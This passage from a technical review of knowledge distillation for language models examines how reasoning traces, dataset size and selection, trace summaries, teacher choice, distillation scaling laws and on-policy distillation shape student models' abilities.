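Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 7B student could go beyond the reasoning boundary of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and concluded that the student had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher. By the test of repeated attempts, this is acquisition rather than elicitation. The finding comes from a single distilled model, but the conference paper also suggests acquisition.

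The comparison gives both models the same number of attempts, but the student's attempts are longer. A trace of several thousand tokens can contain several tries at a problem. Suppose the base model succeeds on one short attempt in 2,000. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 12 per cent. Now suppose the student is no better at any single try, but fits ten tries into each trace and recognises the right one. It then makes 2,560 tries in 256 traces, and its chance of success rises to 72 per cent. Making more tries and checking them lets the student solve problems that the base model would usually miss, but in this example every mathematical idea it uses was already in the base model. Giving both models the same total number of tokens would help to separate this effect from new mathematical ideas.

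R1's own training suggests that a large part of the gain from traces comes from such habits. The first stage, which used only a few thousand examples, raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0. The first stage therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement over the two stages. So few examples could hardly have taught contest mathematics from scratch, so the base model must already have had most of what it needed.

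The full set of 800,000 examples is large enough to teach much more. Assuming 2,500 tokens per example, it contains 2 billion tokens. If the student can compress these to one bit per token, they could carry up to 250 megabytes of information, which is 400 times the size of the program that gave Olmo 3 7B its best GSM8K result. The limit on what a teacher's text can add therefore doesn't rule out new ability here. A rival may also collect far more text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese laboratories, although an exchange may not contain a full trace.

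The claim that distillation only elicits abilities the base model already has is therefore too strong for reasoning. Training on traces can enable a student to solve problems that its base model would almost never solve. But how much a student gains depends heavily on its base model, as the spread in results among DeepSeek's six students shows. It isn't yet clear from the evidence whether students learn new mathematical methods or get better at using familiar ones.

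### Which part of an example matters

Traces are long, and some parts are more useful to a student than others. *Distilling the Essence* (Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2025) divides training examples into the question, the trace and the final answer. In OpenThoughts, the largest source of examples in the study, the trace made up 77 per cent of the tokens and the answer 19 per cent. R1 wrote the text in four of the five datasets. The students were Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Two Qwen3 models at least as large as the students served as teachers, supplying probabilities for each token.

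The student always received the whole example, but the loss covered only chosen parts. Scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 were lowest when the loss covered the answer alone, and slightly higher when it also covered the question. They were much higher whenever the loss covered the trace. Adding the question or the answer to the trace made little difference.

The experiment shows that the polished answer adds little when the trace is available, which agrees with Yu's finding that solutions with wrong final answers were almost as useful as correct ones. The trace was in the student's context when it predicted the answer. In samples of 100 examples from each of two datasets, at least 99 traces had already reached the same final result, so predicting the answer was mostly copying. A student trained only on questions and answers has a harder task and might learn more from it, so the experiment does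 not show that bare answers teach nothing.

Chen and colleagues then removed the second half of every example. Across 30 combinations of models, datasets and tests, the students kept 75 to 99 per cent of the accuracy they reached with complete examples, and about 91 per cent on average. Students trained only on the second half did much worse. The team used GPT-5.1 to find the first correct derivation of the answer in each sampled trace, and that derivation tended to fall near the middle. Most of the rest was checking, tidying and restating. The first half contained two to five phrases such as "wait" on average, so students could still learn from it how to change course during a search.

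The 91 per cent is a share of the final score, not of the improvement. For example, if a student starts at 20 per cent and training on complete examples raises it to 40, then 91 per cent of that final score is 36.4, which is 82 per cent of the gain. Still, these students were trained on no complete traces and solved contest problems nearly as well as those that were. Their base models must already have been able to finish reasoning that had started well, which supports the elicitation explanation.

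Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about a rival. Half of the training loss came from matching the Qwen3 teachers' probabilities, which an API customer usually can't do. The students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters also stayed close to their original scores. The team suggests that these students had too little capacity to benefit, but they may instead have had too little data. DeepSeek's student with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9 per cent on AIME after training on at least 20 times as many examples, although it also started from a base model that specialised in mathematics.

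### Full traces and summaries

Companies that sell access to reasoning models can hide the full trace and show customers a summary instead. A summary keeps the main steps but omits many of the small ones and most failed attempts. Anthropic tested how much this matters to a student model in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026). The scores below come from 许's account of that work, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

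A student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8 per cent for one trained on summarised traces. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model must change the code so that hidden tests pass. If the results were independent samples, the scores would differ by about three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

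The teacher scored 88.6 per cent, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, which takes its figures from Anthropic's documentation. If Anthropic tested all the models in the same way, the student scored 8.2 points below the teacher when trained on full traces and 16.8 points below when trained on summaries. Full traces thus closed about half of the gap that summaries left, but the student trained on them still failed 1.7 times as often as the teacher.

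The Wallstreetcn article does not give the student's score before training, so its overall gain is unknown. If it started at 70 per cent, summaries added less than 2 points and full traces more than 10, so hiding the traces would block most of the benefit. If it started at 40, summaries added 32 points and full traces 40, and hiding the traces would block only a fifth. Either way, a student that reaches 71.8 per cent from summaries probably had a capable base model, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a laboratory with weak pre-training could achieve.

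OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a similar comparison in November 2026. According to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the students trained on coding and defensive security work, and those with exact traces did better than those with summaries. The students had also gone through a light round of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. If exact traces only gave students an easier start, this practice might have been expected to remove the advantage. The advantage survived, as the conference paper's account of the reasoning boundary would predict, but the round may have been too short for the other students to catch up.

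## How the amount and choice of fine-tuning data matter

DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 examples. Within weeks, two other groups reported strong reasoning models trained on a thousand examples or fewer. If so few are enough, a rival can buy them cheaply and without attracting attention, but most of the resulting ability must already have been in its base model. If a rival needs a million, fine-tuning on them is closer to another stage of training.

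### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly contest mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They cut the set to 1,000 by removing badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve, then sampling from about 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

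In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from the same model but used 817 mathematics problems. They had filtered tens of millions of candidates down to problems that even strong reasoning models often failed. They collected solutions from human experts and several models, including R1, and kept correct ones that spelled out the difficult steps and often checked intermediate results.

| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
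|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, s1 team's test | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After 1,000 s1 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Before training, LIMO team's test | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| After 817 LIMO examples | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |

The starting scores differ because the two teams tested the model differently. In the s1 result, the model solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems instead of 8.

Both teams think the model already had the ability, and the s1 experiment is the basis for the argument about pre-training in Yang's thesis. Several details support the teams' view. At one bit per token, s1's 4.7 million tokens carry at most about 590 kilobytes, roughly what Olmo 3 7B needed for its best score on grade-school problems. The LIMO model's score on a Chinese mathematics contest rose from 27.3 to 75.4 per cent, although its training set contained no problems in Chinese. The s1 team also raised their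 model's AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 without further training. Whenever the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, their program replaced it with the word "Wait", so the model kept reasoning.

The choice of examples seemed to matter more than their number. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from the s1 pool gave an AIME score of 36.7, and 1,000 spread evenly across subjects gave 26.7. With the same test settings, the 1,000 selected examples gave 50.0 and the full 59,000 gave 53.3. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that the full set offers no substantial gain, but their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 13 points worse than the selected examples to 20 points better, so the test is too small to show that the other 58,000 examples didn't help.

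### The same examples on weaker base models

If a small dataset only elicits ability a model already has, it should help a less able model much less. Ye and colleagues tested this by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 60.4 per cent on MATH-500, while the newer model scored 57.1 and 94.8 per cent.

The two models differ mainly in the quality of their pre-training data, especially for mathematics and code, so the comparison is good evidence that the base model matters. But it probably overstates the effect of pre-training, because the newer model also had better post-training. Some of the LIMO solutions also came from that model or its variants, so the text may have suited it unusually well.

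A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also gained little when *LIMR* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) fine-tuned it on both datasets. (Liu is also an author of LIMO.) The last row shows the result of reinforcement learning on a similar number of problems.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuned on s1 data | 15.8 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
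| Fine-tuned on LIMO data | 15.8 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,389 problems | 32.5 | 78.0 | 63.8 | 58.1 |

This base model specialises in mathematics, so a lack of mathematical knowledge is not an obvious explanation. It is also large enough to learn long reasoning, because DeepSeek's 7B student started from the same base model and reached 55.5 per cent on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples. A small model seems to need many more examples than a large one before it can reliably reason at length.

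These comparisons use finished models that differ in several ways. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), researchers at Nvidia instead controlled the pre-training data. They added reasoning examples to some models' pre-training, then fine-tuned all the models. Adding the examples during pre-training produced an average gain of 19 per cent, and later fine-tuning could not fully make up the difference, even with more data. Pre-training benefited most from variety in the reasoning examples, while fine-tuning depended more on their quality.

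This finding gives a rival reason to doubt that fine-tuning on text bought from a teacher model can replace good pre-training. But a teacher model can also write reasoning examples for pre-training, so the finding applies more to distillation during fine-tuning than to distillation in general.

### From a thousand examples to a million

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. Scores rose as the training set grew from 316 to 31,600 examples, and the team then expanded it to 1.2 million. The table shows the 7B models from four generations of the project.

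| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

The last generation had only a fifth more examples than the one before, yet its AIME 2025 score was 14.6 points higher. Most of that gain must have come from better questions and a different teacher.

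Results for 32B students differ. The s1 team later replaced the Gemini traces with R1 traces for the same 1,000 questions, and the new model scored 56.7 on AIME 2024 and 50.0 on AIME 2025. The team lists scores of 58.3 and 49.6 for DeepSeek's own 32B student, which was trained on 800 times as many examples. DeepSeek reported 72.6 for its student on AIME 2024, so the size of any advantage depends on the test settings. On the s1 team's figures, the extra data made almost no difference to a 32B student's contest mathematics, whereas a 7B student took 1.2 million examples to reach a similar AIME 2025 score. A strong base model can therefore replace much of the fine-tuning data, at least in mathematics. DeepSeek's larger set also covered programming and writing, and only 18 of the s1 questions were classed as computer science.

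A fine-tuning dataset can grow by adding more answers to the same questions. OpenThoughts3 has up to 16 answers from the teacher model for each question. In a test on science questions with dataset size held fixed, 16 answers per question gave an average score of 36.2, and one answer per question gave 35.0. Several solutions to one problem can show the student model different methods, which may explain why repeating questions does so little harm.

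Repetition did reach a limit in the successor project, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models as agents that work through computer tasks over many steps. When the researchers increased the dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 examples by recording more attempts at the same tasks, scores changed by no more than the margin of error. They then had a model rewrite 997 questions about the Tezos blockchain into more than 21,000 variants. With these included, the same increase in size raised a 32B student's score by 7.7 points on a subset of SWE-bench Verified and by 5.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

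The variants contained no new underlying problems, so new wording alone may have helped, as it did when models learned facts from rewritten documents. The new dataset also included more attempts at tasks that another model had answered at greater length, which could explain some of the gain.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also make later reinforcement learning more effective. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.7 per cent on three agent tests, and reinforcement learning alone raised that only to 3.6. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 traces raised it to 15.1, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.7. Across a wider group of seven tests, the model trained with both methods averaged 27.9, about the same as a copy fine-tuned on 100,000 traces without reinforcement learning (27.4). The gain from reinforcement learning depended on the practice problems used. These results came from the best of eight problem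 sets, and with the other seven the average on the three tests ended between 14.1 and 17.4.

### Which questions to ask the teacher

The choice of fine-tuning tasks matters as well as their number. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, training the 8B student on 10,000 examples from each. Synthetic bug-fixing tasks gave the best score on the SWE-bench subset, 32.3 per cent, but only 6.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Questions from SuperUser, a computer help forum, gave 13.3 per cent on the SWE-bench subset and 10.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench. The lowest-ranked source gave 0.0 and 0.4 per cent, respectively.

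The same pattern appears in reasoning. Fine-tuning on 31,600 examples from the best set of programming questions gave an average score of 27.5 on code tests, while the same number from the best set of mathematics questions gave 12.4. So a rival that wants to copy a model's abilities broadly has to collect examples for each kind of task, as the earlier experiments on task-specific imitation suggest.

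Adding more sources of questions just for variety was less useful. Guha and colleagues got an overall average of 41.3 with code questions from the two best sources and 36.4 with questions from 16 sources, because each additional source was worse than the ones before. Choosing harder questions helped more. When they kept the questions that another model rated most difficult or answered at the greatest length, average scores were about 4 to 6 points higher than with randomly chosen questions.

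LIMO's results also owe much to the difficulty of its training problems. LIMO trained the same 32B model on three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions from R1. Training on past AIME problems gave a score of 51.5 per cent on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than training on easy problems. So 500 old contest problems and one teacher model were enough to reach most of LIMO's score of 57.1, without its elaborate selection. The past AIME problems also closely resembled the AIME 2024 test, although training on them gave the best score on MATH-500 too.

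### Long and short traces

Long traces help large students, but small ones may find them hard to learn from. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models with up to 3 billion parameters do not consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers. Mixing long and short traces, or traces from large and small teachers, worked better than either kind alone.

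*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) tested whether rewriting can make traces easier to learn from. Two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each wrote about 283,000 traces with correct answers. Two other models then shortened these to an average of between 9 and 21 per cent of their original length. The table shows the overall accuracy, in per cent, of four students on tests of mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. The shortened traces in the table are by Llama 3.3 70B, which cut less than the other rewriter.

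| Student | Qwen traces, full | Qwen traces, shortened | gpt-oss traces, full | gpt-oss traces, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 57.7 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 77.6 |

Full traces gave the best results for every student, including the smallest, so long traces can suit a small student if there are enough of them. This does not refute the finding about small models, because the students here had hundreds of thousands of examples and most of the tests were easier than contest mathematics.

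Length itself doesn't seem to help. The gpt-oss teacher's full traces were about half as long as the Qwen teacher's, yet its students did as well or better. A concise teacher may still write out every necessary step, while a rewriter shortening a longer trace may merge or drop steps. Cutting off the Qwen traces at the length of the rewritten ones often gave even worse results, especially for the smaller students.

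Long traces also have a drawback, because students copy their length. On mathematics, the Llama student scored 70.2 per cent after training on shortened Qwen traces and 67.1 per cent after training on full ones, because with full traces it more often reached the test's limit of 8,192 tokens before giving an answer. The same limit may explain part of the gpt-oss teacher's advantage.

The experiment also suggests how much summarized traces help a buyer. When Griot and colleagues trained the 9B student by adjusting only a small set of added weights, it scored 78.1 per cent with bare answers, 81.5 to 83.0 with shortened traces and 86.2 with full ones. Shortened traces thus gave about half the improvement over bare answers that full traces did. This fraction is a rough guide, because no other result with bare answers was stable.

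### The best teacher and the best model

The highest-scoring model is not always the best teacher. R1 scored 8 points higher than Alibaba's QwQ-32B on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam problems. But when Guha and colleagues trained students on each model's answers, QwQ's students did better. They averaged 44.2 against 41.6 for R1's students when the questions were mathematical, and 44.2 against 42.3 when they were about code. In the agent experiments, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five teachers on the tests, but its student did worst, averaging 11.9 per cent. A student of GLM-4.7, an open model, averaged 18.2 per cent.

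Neither team established why. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, so the recordings of GPT-5.3-Codex may have contained less for a student model to learn from. That can't explain the result for R1, whose reasoning traces are open.

QwQ's advantage may come from its similarity to the student, since both are Qwen models. A student gives higher probability to text that resembles its own, so less of the training goes into copying unfamiliar phrasing and more into learning the reasoning. This would also explain why the small Qwen model kept more of its science score after training on text it had rewritten itself. But in Griot's experiment, the smallest Qwen student learned more from gpt-oss than from a Qwen teacher, so similarity can't be the only factor.

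As in Yu's experiment, wrong answers did little harm. By the s1 team's check, only 53.6 per cent of their 1,000 solutions were correct. Guha's team had 63,200 answers to mathematics questions. Training on a random half of them gave an average score of 41.6, compared with 40.0 for a half chosen with GPT's help to exclude wrong answers. One possible reason is that checking for correctness tends to remove the hardest questions.

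The quality of the explanation mattered more than whether the answer was correct. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels by how clearly they explained and checked their steps. Models fine-tuned on the best level scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than those fine-tuned on the worst. This tolerance for wrong answers probably doesn't extend to factual questions, because a false statement doesn't demonstrate a useful method.

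The effects differ greatly in size. Changing the base model moved LIMO's AIME score by 47 points, and changing the source of code questions moved Guha's overall average by up to 17. The choice between R1 and QwQ moved that average by 2 or 3, and checking answers brought no measurable gain. These figures come from different student models and tests, so only their rough order is informative. A rival can choose its questions and teacher freely, but it cannot get a better base model through an API.

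## Learning from the teacher's probabilities and the capacity gap

A laboratory that owns the teacher can distil during pre-training instead of waiting for a finished base model, as Google did with the small models in *Gemma 2* (2024). *Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2025) names Meta's Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick as further examples. Distillation is then a way of doing pre-training, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two gave the student its ability.

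### Distilling during pre-training

The student trains on the same kind of text as in ordinary pre-training, usually with the mixed loss described earlier, so it learns from both the real next token and the teacher's probabilities. After "I work at a", the text has only one next word, such as "hospital", but the teacher also gives probabilities for "gym" and "restaurant", so the student learns more from each sentence.

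*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) measured the effect using a GPT-2 model as the teacher. The distilled student reached a given loss in fewer steps than a normally trained student, even though the teacher had seen no extra data. The reduction in steps was largest on text where many continuations are plausible.

The teacher's work costs a lot of computing. Busbridge and colleagues add up three costs. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and the usual approximations, the total is:

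operations ≈ 6 × N(student) × D(student) + 2 × N(teacher) × D(student) + 6 × N(teacher) × D(teacher)

The first term is for training the student, the second for running the teacher over the student's text and the third for training the teacher. Running a model costs about a third as much per token as training it. For a student with 1 billion parameters and a teacher with 8 billion, each trained on 1 trillion tokens, the costs are:

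| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Running the teacher over the student's text | 16 × 10²¹ |
| Training the teacher | 48 × 10²¹ |

A laboratory can save the teacher's outputs and reuse them for several students, but the saved outputs take up a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, a trillion positions would fill 300 petabytes. Developers therefore keep only the most probable tokens at each position, as *Let the Data Decide* (2026) does.

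A student model may need the teacher's probabilities for only a tiny part of the vocabulary. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to teach one with 1.7 billion. Keeping the teacher's probabilities for 0.01 per cent of the vocabulary, or about 15 tokens out of 150,000, did not lower the student's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Saving those probabilities in advance cut the time per training step by 38 per cent. Students from Nvidia's Nemotron family needed 0.1 per cent, and with less they failed to write the marker that ends their reasoning.

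### The distillation scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. For ordinary pre-training it has this form:

loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the loss that remains however large the model is, because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss shrinks as the number of parameters N and tokens D grows. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

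Busbridge and colleagues worked out a similar law for distillation. Their students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on a part of the corpus that the teacher had not trained on. In some runs the researchers kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and data, and in others they did the reverse.

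In words, the student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a term for how well the student can mimic the teacher. In symbols, with S for the student's loss and T for the teacher's:

S = T + M × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g

M = T^(−c) × (1 + (T / (h × U))^(1/f))^(−e × f)

N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. U is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The bracket in the first line shrinks towards zero as the student gets larger and trains on more text, so a student with unlimited resources would reach the teacher's loss. M measures how hard the teacher is to mimic, and it grows as the teacher's loss falls. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 per cent, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

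In the law, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, T. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should therefore produce equally good students if both teachers have the same loss.

### When distillation saves computing

The law implies that, even if producing the teacher's outputs took no compute, distillation would give a lower loss than ordinary training only up to a certain number of tokens, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that point, ordinary training does as well or better. Distillation therefore gets a student to a given loss sooner, but it does not lower the loss that a model of that size can eventually reach. Ordinary training reaches that minimum with enough text, whereas distillation reaches it only if the teacher suits the student perfectly.

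Distillation saves computing only if the teacher already exists or will also have other uses, such as serving customers or teaching a whole family of smaller models. If a laboratory has to train a teacher just to make one student, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same total computing budget.

When the budget does include the teacher, the law also gives the best way to divide it. As the budget grows, the best teacher size increases until it is slightly larger than the student's, then levels off. Running a very large teacher over trillions of tokens takes so much compute that it is better to train a moderately sized one for longer.

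Goyal and colleagues object that this accounting does not match practice. A laboratory can save the teacher's outputs while training the teacher, or compute them later on cheaper processors. They also expect developers to run short of text before they run short of computing, which would make it more important for a student to learn more from each token. They trained a teacher with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, then trained students with 1 billion parameters on the same tokens. The distilled student generally did better on standard tests than the one trained without distillation.

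This result seems to conflict with the finding that ordinary training catches up, because the student had trained for a very long time, on 1,000 tokens per parameter. However, Busbridge and colleagues compared losses, while Goyal and colleagues compared test scores, which distillation may improve more easily.

On either account, distillation does not replace the student's pre-training. The student still trains on the whole corpus, and someone must first pre-train the teacher. A laboratory that already has a large model can make good small ones more cheaply, but a laboratory without one gains nothing by training a teacher just for this purpose.

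### Why a better teacher can make a worse student

The third result is the capacity gap, which means that past some point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student. It follows from the two parts of the law, which have opposite effects on the student as the teacher improves. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern.

| Teacher's loss | Student's shortfall | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
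| 2.8 | 0.10 | 2.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 2.70 |
| 2.3 | 0.35 | 2.65 |
| 2.1 | 0.60 | 2.70 |

At first the teacher improves faster than the shortfall grows, so the student benefits. From the third row to the fourth, the teacher's loss falls by 0.20 but the shortfall grows by 0.25.

The student cannot simply ignore what it cannot learn. Busbridge and colleagues show why with a simple mathematical model in which learning means fitting a sum of fixed components. Suppose the right answer has 16 components, each with a weight of 1, and the student can represent only the first four. Suppose also that the squares of each model's weights can add up to at most 4, which limits the total weight it can spread over its components.

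A teacher limited to the same four components gives each a weight of 1, and the student copies those weights exactly. Both miss the other 12 components, so both have a squared error of 12. A teacher that can represent all 16 has to spread its budget more thinly and gives each a weight of 0.5. Its squared error falls to 4. But the student copies the weight of 0.5 for each of its four components, and its error rises to 13. The student does worse because the better teacher is less accurate on the four components the student can learn, and the student can't use the teacher's improvement on the other 12.

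Size is only one cause of the gap, though the gap is often described as a difference in size. Busbridge and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial puzzle with easy and hard cases. They kept the teacher's size fixed and gave it increasing amounts of training data. Beyond a certain point, the student got worse. In the scaling law, this turning point depends on the ratio of T to U, which compares how well the teacher has learned with how well the student could learn on its own. How well the student could learn depends partly on how much data it gets, so training it on more text changes which teacher suits it best.

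This helps a rival with a strong base model, because a strong student can make use of a stronger teacher. But Busbridge and colleagues tested only distillation on the teacher's full probabilities. They expect their broader findings to hold for training on a teacher's text, but say they can't be sure. The earlier result that R1 was a worse teacher for Qwen students than the weaker QwQ-32B is consistent with a capacity gap, but it could have other causes.

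### Twenty-four teachers for one student

Lu and Liu tested the choice of teacher more directly. They trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four sizes (0.7 to 8 billion parameters) and six amounts of training data (10 to 300 billion tokens). They then used each teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. For each teacher, they tried six values of α, the share of the loss that comes from the teacher, and reported the best.

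The table shows the student's improvement over ordinary training when the teacher had trained on 300 billion tokens. The perplexity figures are reductions, and accuracy is averaged over 15 tests.

| Teacher's size | Perplexity, same kind of text | Perplexity, other text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 0.9% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 4.3% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
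| 8.0 billion | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

The teacher of the same size as the student raised accuracy most, by 4.3 per cent in relative terms, although the 8-billion-parameter teacher was a better model by every measure. The ordinary student scored 40.1 per cent, so the same-size teacher added about 1.7 percentage points and the largest teacher about 1.1.

A difference of 0.6 points is too small to rely on. Lu and Liu also trained pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point, and at 3.8 billion parameters the two scored 42.2 and 42.9 per cent. Perplexity varies much less between such pairs, so it gives better evidence of a capacity gap. On text unlike the training data, the 8-billion-parameter teacher reduced the student's perplexity by 8.9 per cent when the teacher had been trained on 100 billion tokens, but by only 7.2 per cent when it had been trained on 300 billion,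 even though the extra training had improved the teacher itself.

Some teachers weaker than the student also helped. A 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 50 billion tokens, the same number as the student, reduced perplexity on other kinds of text by 1.6 per cent. A teacher of the same size and training as the student reduced it by 3.5 per cent. Neither teacher was larger than the student or trained on more data, so they probably helped because probabilities are a less noisy signal than single tokens. Weaker teachers worked best with α at about 0.2, which meant the student learned mainly from the real text. The two smallest teachers trained on only 10 billion tokens made the student worse on every measure.

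The experiment also shows a limit to Busbridge's finding that only the teacher's loss matters. When the student learned mostly from the teacher, that finding held for text like the training data. On other text, a smaller teacher trained on more tokens often helped more than a larger one with a lower loss, so a laboratory that picks its teacher by loss alone may not pick the best one.

### Many attempts and copying from context

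Goyal and colleagues found a trade-off in distilled pre-training that average scores do not show. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens, using Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher. On GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, distilled and ordinary models scored about the same with one attempt, but with 16 attempts the distilled model solved 27 per cent and the ordinary model 23 per cent. Also with 16 attempts, a distilled model that took 90 per cent of its loss from the teacher beat an ordinary model trained on twice as much text on two mathematics tests and one programming test.

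Distillation weakened in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use information in its prompt. Goyal and colleagues tested this with the students that had trained on the same 1 trillion tokens as their teacher. The distilled student was worse than the ordinary one at finding facts in long texts and at answering from a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training.

Both effects arise because, where many continuations are possible, the student learns about all of them at once from the teacher's probabilities. Goyal and colleagues analysed the simplest case, in which each token depends only on the one before. A student with a perfect teacher needs to see each token of the vocabulary only once. Without a teacher, the student needs about p/ε² times as much data, where p is the number of possible continuations and ε is the allowed error. With 100 continuations and an error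 of 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 times as much. A model that knows the alternatives better can also try more of them over many attempts.

When only one continuation is correct, the real text already contains it, so the teacher's probabilities can only add noise. If a passage names a person's employer and the name has to appear again later, the model should copy it with near certainty. A teacher that gives the name a probability of 0.9 trains the student to predict it with less confidence than the text warrants. Models do this copying with circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what followed it.

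Goyal and colleagues trained the student on the real text instead of the teacher's probabilities for the 15 per cent of tokens where the teacher was most certain. The student regained some of the performance it had lost on both tasks, and its scores on standard tests did not fall.

They also compared three versions of one teacher: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and one trained further with reinforcement learning. The last produced the best student in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. This complicates the claim that capabilities come from pre-training, because part of what this student gained in pre-training came from its teacher's reinforcement learning.

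### Teaching the student on its own text

In all these experiments the student learns from text it did not write. When it later writes an answer, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and it has had little practice at that. Suppose a student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers once it does. In a 1,000-token answer, about 37 per cent of the text would on average come after a mistake. If the student had learned to recover at once, the figure would be 0.1 per cent.

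On-policy distillation gives it this practice. Song and Zheng describe a loop with these steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and outputs its own probabilities for the next token at every position. It writes nothing itself.
3. The training program compares the two sets of probabilities at each position and moves the student towards the teacher.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the loop starts again.

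A version that needs less compute uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. The score for that token is log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the student gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.50 and the teacher gave it 0.15. If the student writes "Sydney", the score is −1.20, and training makes the word less likely. If it writes "Canberra", the score is +0.98.

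This version shares a weakness with reinforcement learning. A negative score makes the student less likely to write "Sydney" but doesn't indicate what to write instead. The scores of all other tokens rise in proportion to the probability the student already gives them, so a right answer with a very low probability gains almost nothing. The full set of probabilities shows which token the teacher rates most likely.

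The teacher can also be a poor guide to text it would never have written. Song and Zheng report that a teacher solves fewer math problems correctly when it continues from a longer stretch of the student's work. Training can also be unstable. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), plain on-policy distillation on a set of logic puzzles improved the student at first, then collapsed midway through the run.

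### Qwen3's comparison with reinforcement learning

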